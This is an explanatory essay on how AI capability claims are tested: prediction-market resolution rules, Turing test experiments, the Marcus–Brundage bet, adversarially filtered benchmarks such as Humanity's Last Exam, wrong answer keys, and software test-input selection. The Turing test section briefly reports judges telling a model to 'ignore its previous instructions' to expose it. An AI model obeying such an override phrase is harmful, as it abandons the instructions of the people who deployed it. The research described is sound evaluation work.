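The rule also doesn't set a success rate at which a model counts as "able to solve" a task. Benx gave one in the comments on an earlier version of the market, which ran to the end of 2024 (Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*). People and models would both get five problems and need to solve three, though "50% or any other threshold would work too". One trader objected that his company couldn't use a language model to interpret date ranges, because it was right about 80% of the time and the job needed 99%. He was confident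 that an average person with clear instructions would reach 99%.

He had a point, because a system that is right 80% of the time solves at least three problems out of five about 94% of the time, so Benx's test would hardly ever catch the difference. In reply to a similar question, Benx said that a task can contain its own standard, such as "solve ten out of ten easy Sudokus". But if each of the five problems is a set of ten that must all be right, the 80% system passes only about 1% of the time, while a person who is right 99% of the time still passes 99% of the time. Whoever words the task can therefore choose the threshold that determines whether the system passes.

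It is also unclear what counts as one task. A trader reported that ChatGPT had found two s's in "Blessings", which has three. That wrong answer may be a failure if the task is to count the letters in that word, but it is one failure among many possible trials if the task is to count letters in any word.

Benx did not expect anyone to run a statistical study of what most people can do. When one trader offered 78.1 × 63.2 as a task that ChatGPT got wrong, another doubted that most humans could do it.

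The rule also encourages adversarial selection. People who bet on YES profit from finding a task that every model fails, and people who bet on NO profit from finding a prompt that gets a model to pass it. If each proposed task had a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating every model, the chance of a YES would be about 2% with 20 proposals and more than 99% with 5,000, even though the models would be equally good in both cases. Prizes can increase the number of proposals, and Manifold's *What is the best "Human-solvable, machine-hard puzzle"* offered 5,000 units of play money for one. In Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, the creator planned to settle the question by asking for counterexamples and judging them personally.

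### Two hours with expert judges

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The case family is every conversation they might have. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a demanding version of the test. Manifold's *AGI When?* refers its traders to the Metaculus criteria and credits them to Matthew Barnett.

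"Long" means at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. "Informed" means that the judges and the human participants have an expert understanding of current AI systems and the ways they fail. The test is "adversarial" because the judges do their best to expose the AI and the human participants do their best to show that they are human. If an answer looks odd, the judges can spend the next half hour testing for the same weakness.

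An AI can make many mistakes and still pass, because people make mistakes too. But a judge who knows one question that people get right and the AI always gets wrong may not need any others. A task that produced a YES on Manifold would be a good candidate for that question, at least if people could do it without the hour of training.

To pass, the AI needs at least half of the judges to rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. If there are five human participants, each of those judges has to rank it above only one of them. An AI that nobody could tell from a person would be ranked last of the six by one judge in six. The rule allows half of the judges to rank it last, so it can pass even if they pick it out three times as often as they would by guessing. The rule is much stricter with only one human participant, because at least half of the judges must then rate the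 AI as more human than that person, and a perfect imitator would have only about a 50% chance of achieving this.

The terms set no minimum number of judges. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of convincing each judge, independently. It has a 5% chance of convincing at least ten of twenty judges, but a 51% chance of convincing at least one of two. Metaculus administrators can reject a badly designed test, so they would presumably reject one with only two judges. But they don't have to count failed tests, because the question resolves on the first published success. If ten teams each tested this AI with twenty judges, the chance of at least one pass would be 39%.

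In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029, but forecasters were far from certain. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of a pass before 12 August 2026 and a 25% chance of one after September 2033.

Recent experiments have used ordinary judges and shorter conversations. In Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, students and paid online workers chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without those instructions. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in 23%. The researchers also ran 15-minute games, in which judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, according to Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human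 than actual humans*.

Each game had one human participant, so GPT-4.5's 73% would satisfy the numerical part of the Metaculus rule, but not the requirements for length and expertise. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the best possible result for a machine is 50%, since a perfect imitation should leave the judge guessing. At 73%, the judges had noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed their answers, and an informed judge might do something similar.

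The judges' questions also suggest that training might help. In 61% of games they made small talk. They did better when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks such as telling the AI to ignore its previous instructions, though few did this. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who used these methods may simply have been more skilful. Participants' self-reported knowledge of language models made no consistent difference to their accuracy, so it is unclear how much better real experts would do.

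Longer games haven't settled the matter. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, lasting 30 to 100 minutes, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the imitator. The judges were right in 17 games and wrong in 16. The researchers treated the other three as undecided because those judges marked themselves as uncertain. Many judges believed that only a human would write colloquial Finnish. Of 23 judgements based on this belief, 2 were correct and 15 were wrong. Judgements based on the presumed abilities and weaknesses of language models were right more often than wrong.

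The Finnish study counted the model as passing if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This rule is easier to meet in a small study. If the judges had been able to pick the human 65% of the time, their accuracy over 36 games would still not have differed significantly from chance about half the time. The Metaculus rule would require the AI to win at least 18 of the 36 games. The AI won 16, so the result would depend on which way the three uncertain judges were leaning.

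Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one of 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They excluded judges from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said that the judge should not be an expert on machines. The choice of model may explain the result more than the lack of a time limit does, since GPT-4-Turbo is much older than ChatGPT 5.2, which did well in long games. The result may therefore not show that ordinary people can expose an AI if they have enough time.

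### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus has a bet of his own with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks for the bet. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking. But both men have promised to donate their own stake even if they win, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity.

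The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to be able to do four of them and human experts to be able to do two more, and say the other four push the limits of the most capable people. Brundage wins if AI does at least eight of the ten, so one odd failure won't decide the bet. Even if AI does all six easier tasks, it must also do at least two of the hardest four, which are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making the Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

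Several of these tasks each cover an open-ended set of cases. One requires an AI to master the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours, and another requires it to write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines "reliably". The bet sets no number of games or programs for the judges to try, and no limit on how many failures they should accept. A system that writes a bug-free program nine times out of ten could pass or fail, depending on how the judges interpret "reliably".

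Marcus and Brundage fixed this problem for the proofs. The list originally required the AI to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, so a single failure would have refuted the claim. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they added a footnote that limits the test to proofs that build on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries, or close to it. The AI must correctly translate all of 20 papers from different areas.

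This is still a hard test, because a system that handles 95% of suitable papers would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need to handle about 97% to have an even chance of passing. But a system with a perfect score on 20 randomly drawn papers could still plausibly fail on up to 14% of suitable papers. The footnote doesn't specify who picks the papers, or whether a system that gets 19 right can try again with another 20.

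A panel that both men accept will decide everything else, and it may consult outsiders and take months. The panel has to judge what is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. It can count a task as done even if nobody has built a system for it. This keeps Marcus from winning just because no company expected to profit from automating obituaries, but it requires the judges to estimate the results of tests that nobody has run. Every possible count is either below eight or not, so the bet has no gap like Manifold's, but forecasting it also requires predicting how the panel will judge.

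### Rewriting the Manifold rule

Changing the current market's rule would be unfair to people who have already traded on it. The version below is for a successor market that closes at the end of 2027.

1. On 1 September, the judges record the top three publicly available language models on a leaderboard named when the market opens. Only these versions count.
2. During September, anyone may submit one task, consisting of a page of instructions and a program that generates new problems with their answers. The judges apply the market's existing limits and reject tasks that bundle several problems into one. If more than 50 tasks remain, they draw 50 by lot.
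3. During October, anyone may submit prompts. For each model and task, the judges keep the prompt that does best on practice problems.
4. On 1 November, the judges generate 50 new problems for each task. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, and solves the task if it makes at most five mistakes.
5. If all three models fail a task, they try 50 more new problems under the same conditions.
6. If all three fail again, 40 randomly chosen literate people aged 12 to 70 get an hour's training and try ten new problems each, with 15 minutes per problem. A person solves the task by making at most one mistake.
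7. The market resolves YES if at least 21 of the 40 people solve such a task. Otherwise it resolves NO.
8. The judges are three people with no money on either side, whom the creator names when the market opens. They settle disputes by majority, and must decide all disputes about tasks and answer keys before 1 November.

Recording the models first prevents arguments about which ones are "top". It also prevents leakage, because developers cannot train a recorded version on tasks that appear later. The disadvantage is that a model released in November doesn't count.

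The second clause requires a program, which turns "Blessings" into the task of counting letters in any word. This also excludes a task one trader asked about, thinking of two numbers and adding them, because it has no fixed answer to check. The deadline prevents someone from producing a puzzle on New Year's Eve, a case for which Benx had suggested waiting a few weeks. People can still search for tasks that the models fail, and they should, because the question is whether such a task exists. But the limit of 50 keeps the result from depending on how many tasks they can submit.

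The prompts need a deadline for a similar reason. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with any of twenty prompts. With one prompt chosen in advance, it has about a 5% chance of making at most five mistakes on 50 problems. If its supporters could try all twenty prompts on separate sets of 50 problems and keep the best result, the chance would be 63%.

Allowing five mistakes follows the logic of acceptance sampling. A model that is right 95% of the time passes a given task 96% of the time, while the 80% model nearly always fails, which addresses the trader's complaint about date ranges. The judges could instead have given each model five attempts at each of ten problems, but they would have learned less about how it does on all the others.

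Even the 95% model would fail about two of the 50 tasks by bad luck. Three models may also have bad luck together if a draw contains many problems they all find hard. The second set of problems makes such bad luck much less likely to produce a YES. A single 95% model has about a 1 in 700 chance of failing the same task twice.

The judges test people instead of arguing about whether most humans can multiply 78.1 by 63.2. The baseline for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard for AI, would not be enough. Willison (2025) quotes Greg Kamradt's announcement that at least two people solved every task, which shows that some people can do each task but not that most can. Forty people are enough to distinguish a task that 70% of the population can do from one that 30% can, but not to settle a case close to 50%. Each person gets ten problems instead of 50 because 50 could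 take more than twelve hours. The training and the test could still take 140 hours of people's time for a single task, so the judges test people only on tasks that the models have failed twice.

The seventh clause settles cases that would otherwise be neither YES nor NO. If model A fails one task and model B fails another, the market resolves NO. So a NO would mean only that this search found no task of the required kind, not that some model can do everything most people can.

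The last clause responds to a trader who avoided the 2024 market because its creator had bet on NO. It also prevents the judges from deciding what counts as a simple task after seeing which tasks the models fail. The puzzle market with the prize had this kind of trouble, as its creator was still explaining what "solvable by machine" meant in November 2025, after trading had begun. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders now use the slang word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality. Under the new rule, traders might still disagree with the judges about what counts as "specific knowledge", but they would know the ruling before the models took the test.

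## Question sets that keep only what a model got wrong

A trader who bets YES on Manifold's question about simple tasks needs one task that every model fails, while some researchers collect thousands of failures and publish them as a benchmark for other models. They do this mainly because the best models already get nearly everything right on ordinary tests. But selecting questions this way makes the scores hard to interpret, and questions with a wrong answer key are more likely to be kept than good ones.

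### Write, try, keep

In *adversarial data collection*, a person writes a question and records the correct answer. A model then answers the question while the writer waits. If the model is right, the writer drops the question or changes it and tries again. If the model is wrong, the question goes into the set, usually after someone else has checked it.

Adversarial NLI, from 2020, is a well-known early example. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a text and a statement and decides whether the text implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The text "Anna has one brother and no sisters" implies "Anna has a sibling", contradicts "Anna has a sister", and neither implies nor contradicts "Anna is older than her brother". *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how writers produced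 the set in three rounds, trying to fool first BERT-Large, a language model from Google, and then RoBERTa-Large, a stronger related model. Before each new round, the researchers trained the model on the questions from earlier rounds, so old tricks were less likely to work again.

AdversarialQA, also from 2020, uses questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage. It has three sets, each written to fool a different model. In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a platform where people can keep writing questions to fool new models.

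An algorithm called AFLite makes the selection automatically, starting from a set of questions that already exists:

1. An adversary model, such as BERT, turns each question into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. The program trains a simple classifier on a random part of the set, using only these numbers, and has it predict the answers to the rest. It repeats this with many random parts.
3. For each question, the program calculates how often the classifiers predicted the recorded answer. It deletes the questions on which they did best, as long as their success rate was above a threshold.
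4. It repeats the second and third steps with the remaining questions, and stops when there is little left to delete.

A classifier this simple probably can't reason about the text. If it still predicts the answer, the wording may be giving the answer away.

### How any model can score zero

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Suppose one model gets 99% of 10,000 questions right and another gets 60%. If we keep only the questions a given model got wrong, the first model scores zero on a set of 100 and the second scores zero on a set of 4,000. We can do this to any model that ever makes a mistake, so we can't tell from the zero whether the model is good or bad.

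In an experiment by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021), a BERT model gave exactly the right answer to 73% of ordinary questions and to 0% of the questions that people had successfully written to fool it.

Bowman adds that models similar to the target should also do badly, whatever their ability. The same experiment supports this. RoBERTa got 29% right on a random selection of the questions that people wrote to fool BERT, but 7% on those that did fool BERT.

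In general, a model's score on another model's mistakes depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If A is the model that selected the questions and B takes the test afterwards, then

score of B = 1 − (share of all questions that both get wrong) / (share that A gets wrong).

The table gives an invented example with two such test-takers, B and C.

| Model | Wrong on all questions | Wrong together with A | Score on A's mistakes |
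|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 5% | 2.5% | 75% |
| C | 8% | 1% | 90% |

C makes more mistakes than B in general but gets the higher score here, because its mistakes have less in common with A's.

Bowman points out that many disagreements about language questions are matters of judgement, so even a careful person will sometimes differ from the majority answer. If we collected only those questions, that person would score zero too. He also found papers that cite Adversarial NLI for sweeping claims, such as that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions were collected. Like any failures found by searching, these questions can show that a model sometimes mishandles negation, but not how often.

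AFLite doesn't force a score of zero, because its classifiers are much weaker than the models later tested on the set. Bowman thinks it can still distort absolute scores by any amount. He treats whether such sets can compare models fairly as a separate question.

### The case for collecting failures

Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues explain why researchers collect questions that fool a model. Models can do well on a popular benchmark by exploiting patterns that hold only in that benchmark. For example, if most passages contain only one date, a model can answer most "when" questions by copying the date. A random sample from the same source has the same pattern, so it won't expose the trick, but a person trying to fool the model may soon think of a passage with two dates. Researchers hope that such questions will make more demanding tests, and that models trained on them will rely less on superficial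 patterns.

Another reason to filter questions is that a random set must be large to separate two strong models. To distinguish a model that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, testers need roughly 2,300 random questions for each model, and even then they have a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. Those thousands of questions would produce only a few dozen mistakes.

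Collecting questions over several rounds can also show whether a model is improving. Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found it harder to fool a model after each round of training. If writers used to succeed on every third attempt and now succeed on every thirtieth, the model has probably improved. Bowman's argument doesn't apply to this success rate, because the rate counts the questions the model got right as well as the ones it got wrong. But the writers have to be equally skilled and motivated in each round, because the rate depends on their effort as well as on the model, as did the result of Marcus's search for pictures that GPT-4o couldn't draw.

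Bowman accepts that these sets are useful for understanding the limits of models and their training data, so the two sides disagree less than it may seem. The failures are real, but he objects to using them to calculate a percentage score.

### Eighteen adversaries and their rankings

Even if a set of questions that a model got wrong can't measure ability, it might still rank models correctly. Phang and colleagues tested this by running AFLite with 18 adversary models on four existing question sets, two for language inference and two for common-sense reasoning. The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers changed the algorithm slightly so that it learned only from the training questions and then filtered the test questions separately. They then scored all 18 models on each filtered test.

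Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for every model. On one of the inference sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and guessing gets about 33%. Scores on the common-sense sets changed less, and most models stayed well above chance.

But the ranking of the models depended on which adversary was used to filter the questions. Strong adversaries badly scrambled the ranking on the inference sets. The better models still tended to score higher on the common-sense sets, though not in a consistent order.

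Part of this is probably noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. Suppose 500 questions remain and two models have true success rates of 40% and 43%. The weaker model will score higher about one time in six, if chance affects the two scores independently.

Phang and colleagues also found an effect that noise can't easily explain. When a model took a test that AFLite had filtered using the same underlying model, it usually dropped several places in the ranking, and it never rose. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their places. Phang and colleagues concluded that such a test can be unfairly hard for the model used to filter it and for closely related models.

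The human-written sets showed signs of the same problem. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored about as well as guessing, and the largest models scored higher. RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below guessing. A model that simply lacked the ability to answer would score about as well as guessing, so the rest of the drop must come from how the questions were selected. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for these sets, so this part of the evidence is thin.

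The filter also tended to keep questions on which people disagree. For the inference sets, five people had labelled each test question, and the original researchers had kept it if at least three agreed. The stronger the adversary, the lower the average agreement on the questions that AFLite kept. Agreement was consistently high on the questions that it deleted in the first round. Some of the remaining questions may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, but Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many were of each kind. A comparison of models on the filtered test therefore uses the questions with the least reliable labels.

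They advised researchers to evaluate many different models, and not to judge how hard a set is by the score of the model that helped to make it, but they didn't reject the method. In a workshop version of the study (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), they added a third method, which alters existing questions to fool a model, and found similar problems. Their advice was to "tread carefully".

### What happens when people try to fool a model

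The other hope was that failures would make good training material. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment, which is unusual in this field. They showed online workers the first hundred words of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each. They randomly assigned workers to try to fool BERT, try to fool another model, ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model involved. Everyone got 75 cents for five questions, and workers trying to fool a model got another 15 cents for each success, so they could double their pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 passages.

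The researchers then made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the work on BERT. The first contained ordinary questions. The second contained a random selection of the questions people wrote to try to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded, and the third contained only the questions that had fooled it. All three sets had the same number of questions for each passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

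| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on attempts to fool BERT | Trained on successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, part written against RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP, also an adversarial set | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| NewsQA, questions about news articles | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |

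Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but usually worsened them elsewhere. With BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside test sets, and the gain was more than ten percentage points on six of those nine.

The last two columns isolate the effect of keeping only the questions a model got wrong, because the same people wrote both sets under the same incentives. Discarding the questions that model got right lowered RoBERTa's scores on the three ordinary tests by another five or six points.

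The mix of questions may be one reason. BERT seems to have been good at dates, and the workers noticed. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts to fool BERT and only 50 of the successful attempts. The workers also wrote more questions that required arithmetic. The mix in a set of failures therefore reflects one model's weaknesses and the writers' wish to earn bonuses quickly. A model trained on this mix gets few of the easy questions that make up much of ordinary use.

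The experiment covered only one round of collection, with models from 2018 to 2020. Phang and colleagues mention other work in which models did better after training on data from many rounds. So the result is evidence against replacing ordinary data with a single round of adversarial data, but it is weaker evidence about a platform that collects data for years.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent set of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues published in January 2025 in a paper of the same name. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran the project. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 public questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the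 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, attempted those without pictures. All the models had to fail a question that required a short exact answer, but one could be right on a multiple-choice question. This allowance makes sense because a model can guess the right answer by luck. If six models don't know the answer and guess independently among five options, the question has a 26% chance of passing the filter when all of them must be wrong, and a 66% chance when one may be right.

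Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. Human reviewers and the organisers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. They kept some questions private to check later for leakage.

The table combines the launch scores with later ones from the version of the paper that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

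| Model | Used in the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (after launch) | no | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (after launch) | no | 21.6% |
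| GPT-5 (after launch) | no | 25.3% |

GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and stronger models have followed, so 25.3% may no longer be the record. The project's website lists newer results.

Phan and colleagues say the low scores at launch are partly by design, so GPT-4o's 2.7% doesn't mean that it could answer only that share of hard academic questions. About a quarter of the exam is multiple-choice, with five or more options. If all of these questions had exactly five, someone who guessed on them and left the rest blank would score about 4.8%. GPT-4o did worse than that, much as RoBERTa did worse than guessing on Adversarial NLI. Phan and colleagues also say that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

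The filter models scored above zero on the exact-answer questions, though they had failed them all before, because models answer partly by chance. Suppose a model can never solve 1,000 of the submitted questions and solves another 1,000 half the time. After it attempts each question once, the filter keeps the first 1,000 and about 500 of the others. On a second attempt, the model solves about 250 of these 1,500 and scores 17%. Phan and colleagues could have repeated the filter until the scores approached zero, but chose not to.

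Comparisons between the models in the table may be slightly unfair. On text questions, o3-mini beat o1 by 13.4% to 7.8%, but o1 was used to filter the questions and o3-mini was not. GPT-5 wasn't used either, so part of its lead over GPT-4o could come from the filter. Grok 2 also wasn't used and still scored only 3.0%, which gives a rough check. If it was about as good as GPT-4o, the filter lowered scores only slightly for models of that generation, and most of the later rise is real improvement.

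### Why wrong answer keys survive

Every model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its recorded answer is wrong. In the second case, a model that answers correctly counts as failing, and the question goes through to the next stage.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 3% of them have a wrong answer key. That makes 30 faulty questions and 970 sound ones. If the models solve 80% of the sound questions, the filter removes 776 and leaves 194. All 30 faulty questions remain, provided no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The faulty share rises from 3% to 13% (30 of 224) because the filter removed most of the sound questions.

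If *w* is the share of submissions with a wrong key and *s* is the share of sound questions that the models solve, the share of faulty questions after filtering is

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)).

With *w* fixed at 3%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound questions that the models solve | Faulty questions among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 13% |
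| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 99% | 76% |

Using a better model as the filter therefore increases the share of flawed questions in the set. Once the models can solve 99% of the sound questions that people submit, three-quarters of the questions that "stump" them are flawed. The same thing can happen to a coding benchmark if its tests reject correct programs.

The human reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could have removed these errors, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would for specialised research questions. After the launch, the organisers paid readers to report errors, asked students to work through a sample of questions, and removed questions that a model could answer with a simple web search.

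In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no pictures. The audit used an AI search agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

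Phan and colleagues had audited two samples of 200 questions before the release. They used the first to find common types of faulty question and removed or revised others like them. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answer key. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be from 11% to 21%. After FutureHouse published its results, Phan and colleagues had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found about 18% disagreement. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to the FutureHouse result.

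Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for counting an error. Phan and colleagues defend the more lenient rule with cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments, which outsiders can hardly check. This is a fair reason not to call every disagreement an error, but such questions also weaken the answer key, because a model that relies on the published literature may lose points for giving the best-supported answer.

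The 3% in the example above is realistic. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, got past the models. If every faulty question got past them, and the human reviewers then removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an error rate of 2.9% among the attempts would have been enough to produce 15.4% in the final exam. This calculation is rough, since one question may account for several attempts and not every disagreement is an error, but it shows that the contributors needn't have been careless.

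Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 15.4% of the key is wrong and models never match the wrong answers, a perfect model will score about 85%. Those errors would account for about a fifth of the points lost by GPT-5, which scores 25.3%, and about three-fifths of those lost by a model that scores 75%. A comparison between two models near the top would depend largely on which one happened to give the same wrong answers as the key. Phan and colleagues plan to keep correcting the questions and adding new ones in a version called HLE-Rolling.

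### Puzzles that two people have solved

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) selected the puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* based on people's success in solving them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers tried to design puzzles that would be hard for AI, for instance by avoiding ones that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. They then tested the puzzles on 407 members of the public, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved.

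A puzzle advanced only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. After further checks, at least two people had solved every puzzle in the final test sets. This protects strongly against a wrong answer key, because a solution grid can have hundreds of cells in up to ten colours, and two people working separately would almost never produce the same wrong grid by chance. Broken puzzles therefore couldn't plausibly explain why the best models scored about 3% in May 2025. The check is weaker against ambiguity, because a puzzle may have a second reasonable solution that those two people didn't think of.

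The rule is also lenient about difficulty. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two people will solve it is 62% when ten try it, but 4% when two do. The people tested solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, so a typical person would fall well short of a perfect score.

A similar check would have removed nearly all the wrong keys from Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose two experts independently answer each question in the filtered set, where 13% of the questions are faulty. If each expert solves 60% of the sound questions and matches a wrong key 2% of the time, then keeping only the questions where both match the key leaves about one faulty question in 6,000. More errors would survive if the experts shared a misconception. The check would also remove 64% of the sound questions, probably including most of the hardest.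 Chollet and colleagues could accept such a loss because their puzzles need no special knowledge and almost anyone can test them, but for some questions in Humanity's Last Exam it may be hard to find even two people in the world qualified to try.

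## Test suites for computer programs

The answer key for a computer program is a test suite, a list of inputs with the results a correct program should produce, whereas the key for a question in Humanity's Last Exam is usually a word or a number. The program's case family is every input it accepts. A function that sorts lists of numbers accepts infinitely many lists, and its suite may contain ten of them.

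A suite can be wrong in two ways. A faulty function that happens to sort all ten lists correctly gets a false pass. If the suite expects descending order but the instructions never mentioned it, a function that correctly sorts in ascending order gets a false fail.

### Random inputs or one from each class

Software engineers argued about how to choose test inputs long before they tested language models. In *partition testing*, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and tries at least one from each. For the sorting function, the classes could be empty lists, lists with repeated numbers, and lists that are already in order. In *random testing*, the tester draws from all inputs without regard to class. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two books from the late 1970s. One described random testing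 as "probably the poorest" method, and the other recommended it for the final tests of a program.

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in a simulation of programs with 25 or 50 classes of input. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. Partition testing took one input from each class, and random testing drew the same number from all the inputs. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure, although most people had expected it to do much better because it uses what the tester knows about the program. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing could be the better choice if defining the classes took a lot of work.

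The formulas make this less surprising. If the program's failure rate is *f*, then *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. One test from each of *k* classes, with failure rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, finds one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₖ).

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the program fails on half the inputs in one class and on none in the others. Ten partition tests, one per class, find a failure 50% of the time, and ten random tests find one 40% of the time. If the program fails on every input in the bad class, the figures are 100% and 65%. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) showed that random testing is at least 63% as effective as partition testing in this simple model, even under the assumptions that most favour partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor also reran the 1984 simulation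 with many other settings, and random testing was at least 80% as effective every time.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, found mathematically that partition testing can also be worse than random testing. For example, suppose 90% of inputs are in class A, where the program fails one time in ten, and the rest are in class B, where it never fails. Ten random tests find at least one failure 61.1% of the time. Five tests from each class do so only 41% of the time, because only half of them are from class A.

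They proved that this can't happen if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. With one test per class, the chance of missing every failure is the product of the classes' success rates. For a given average, that product is largest when the rates are all equal, and it then equals the chance that random testing misses every failure. Chen and Yu later extended the result to classes of different sizes, if each gets tests in proportion to its size. In the example, nine tests from A and one from B find a failure 61.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues say that, under certain conditions, this proportional method is the only kind of partition testing that beats random testing wherever the failures are. The improvement may be small, as it is in the example.

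Targeted tests find a fault in far fewer tries than random tests when the tester has a good idea where the program will fail. Yoo's lecture slides, *Random Testing*, give the example of a function that fails only when its input is zero. A tester who draws whole numbers at random would need more than four billion tests, on average, to find the fault, but many programmers would try zero first.

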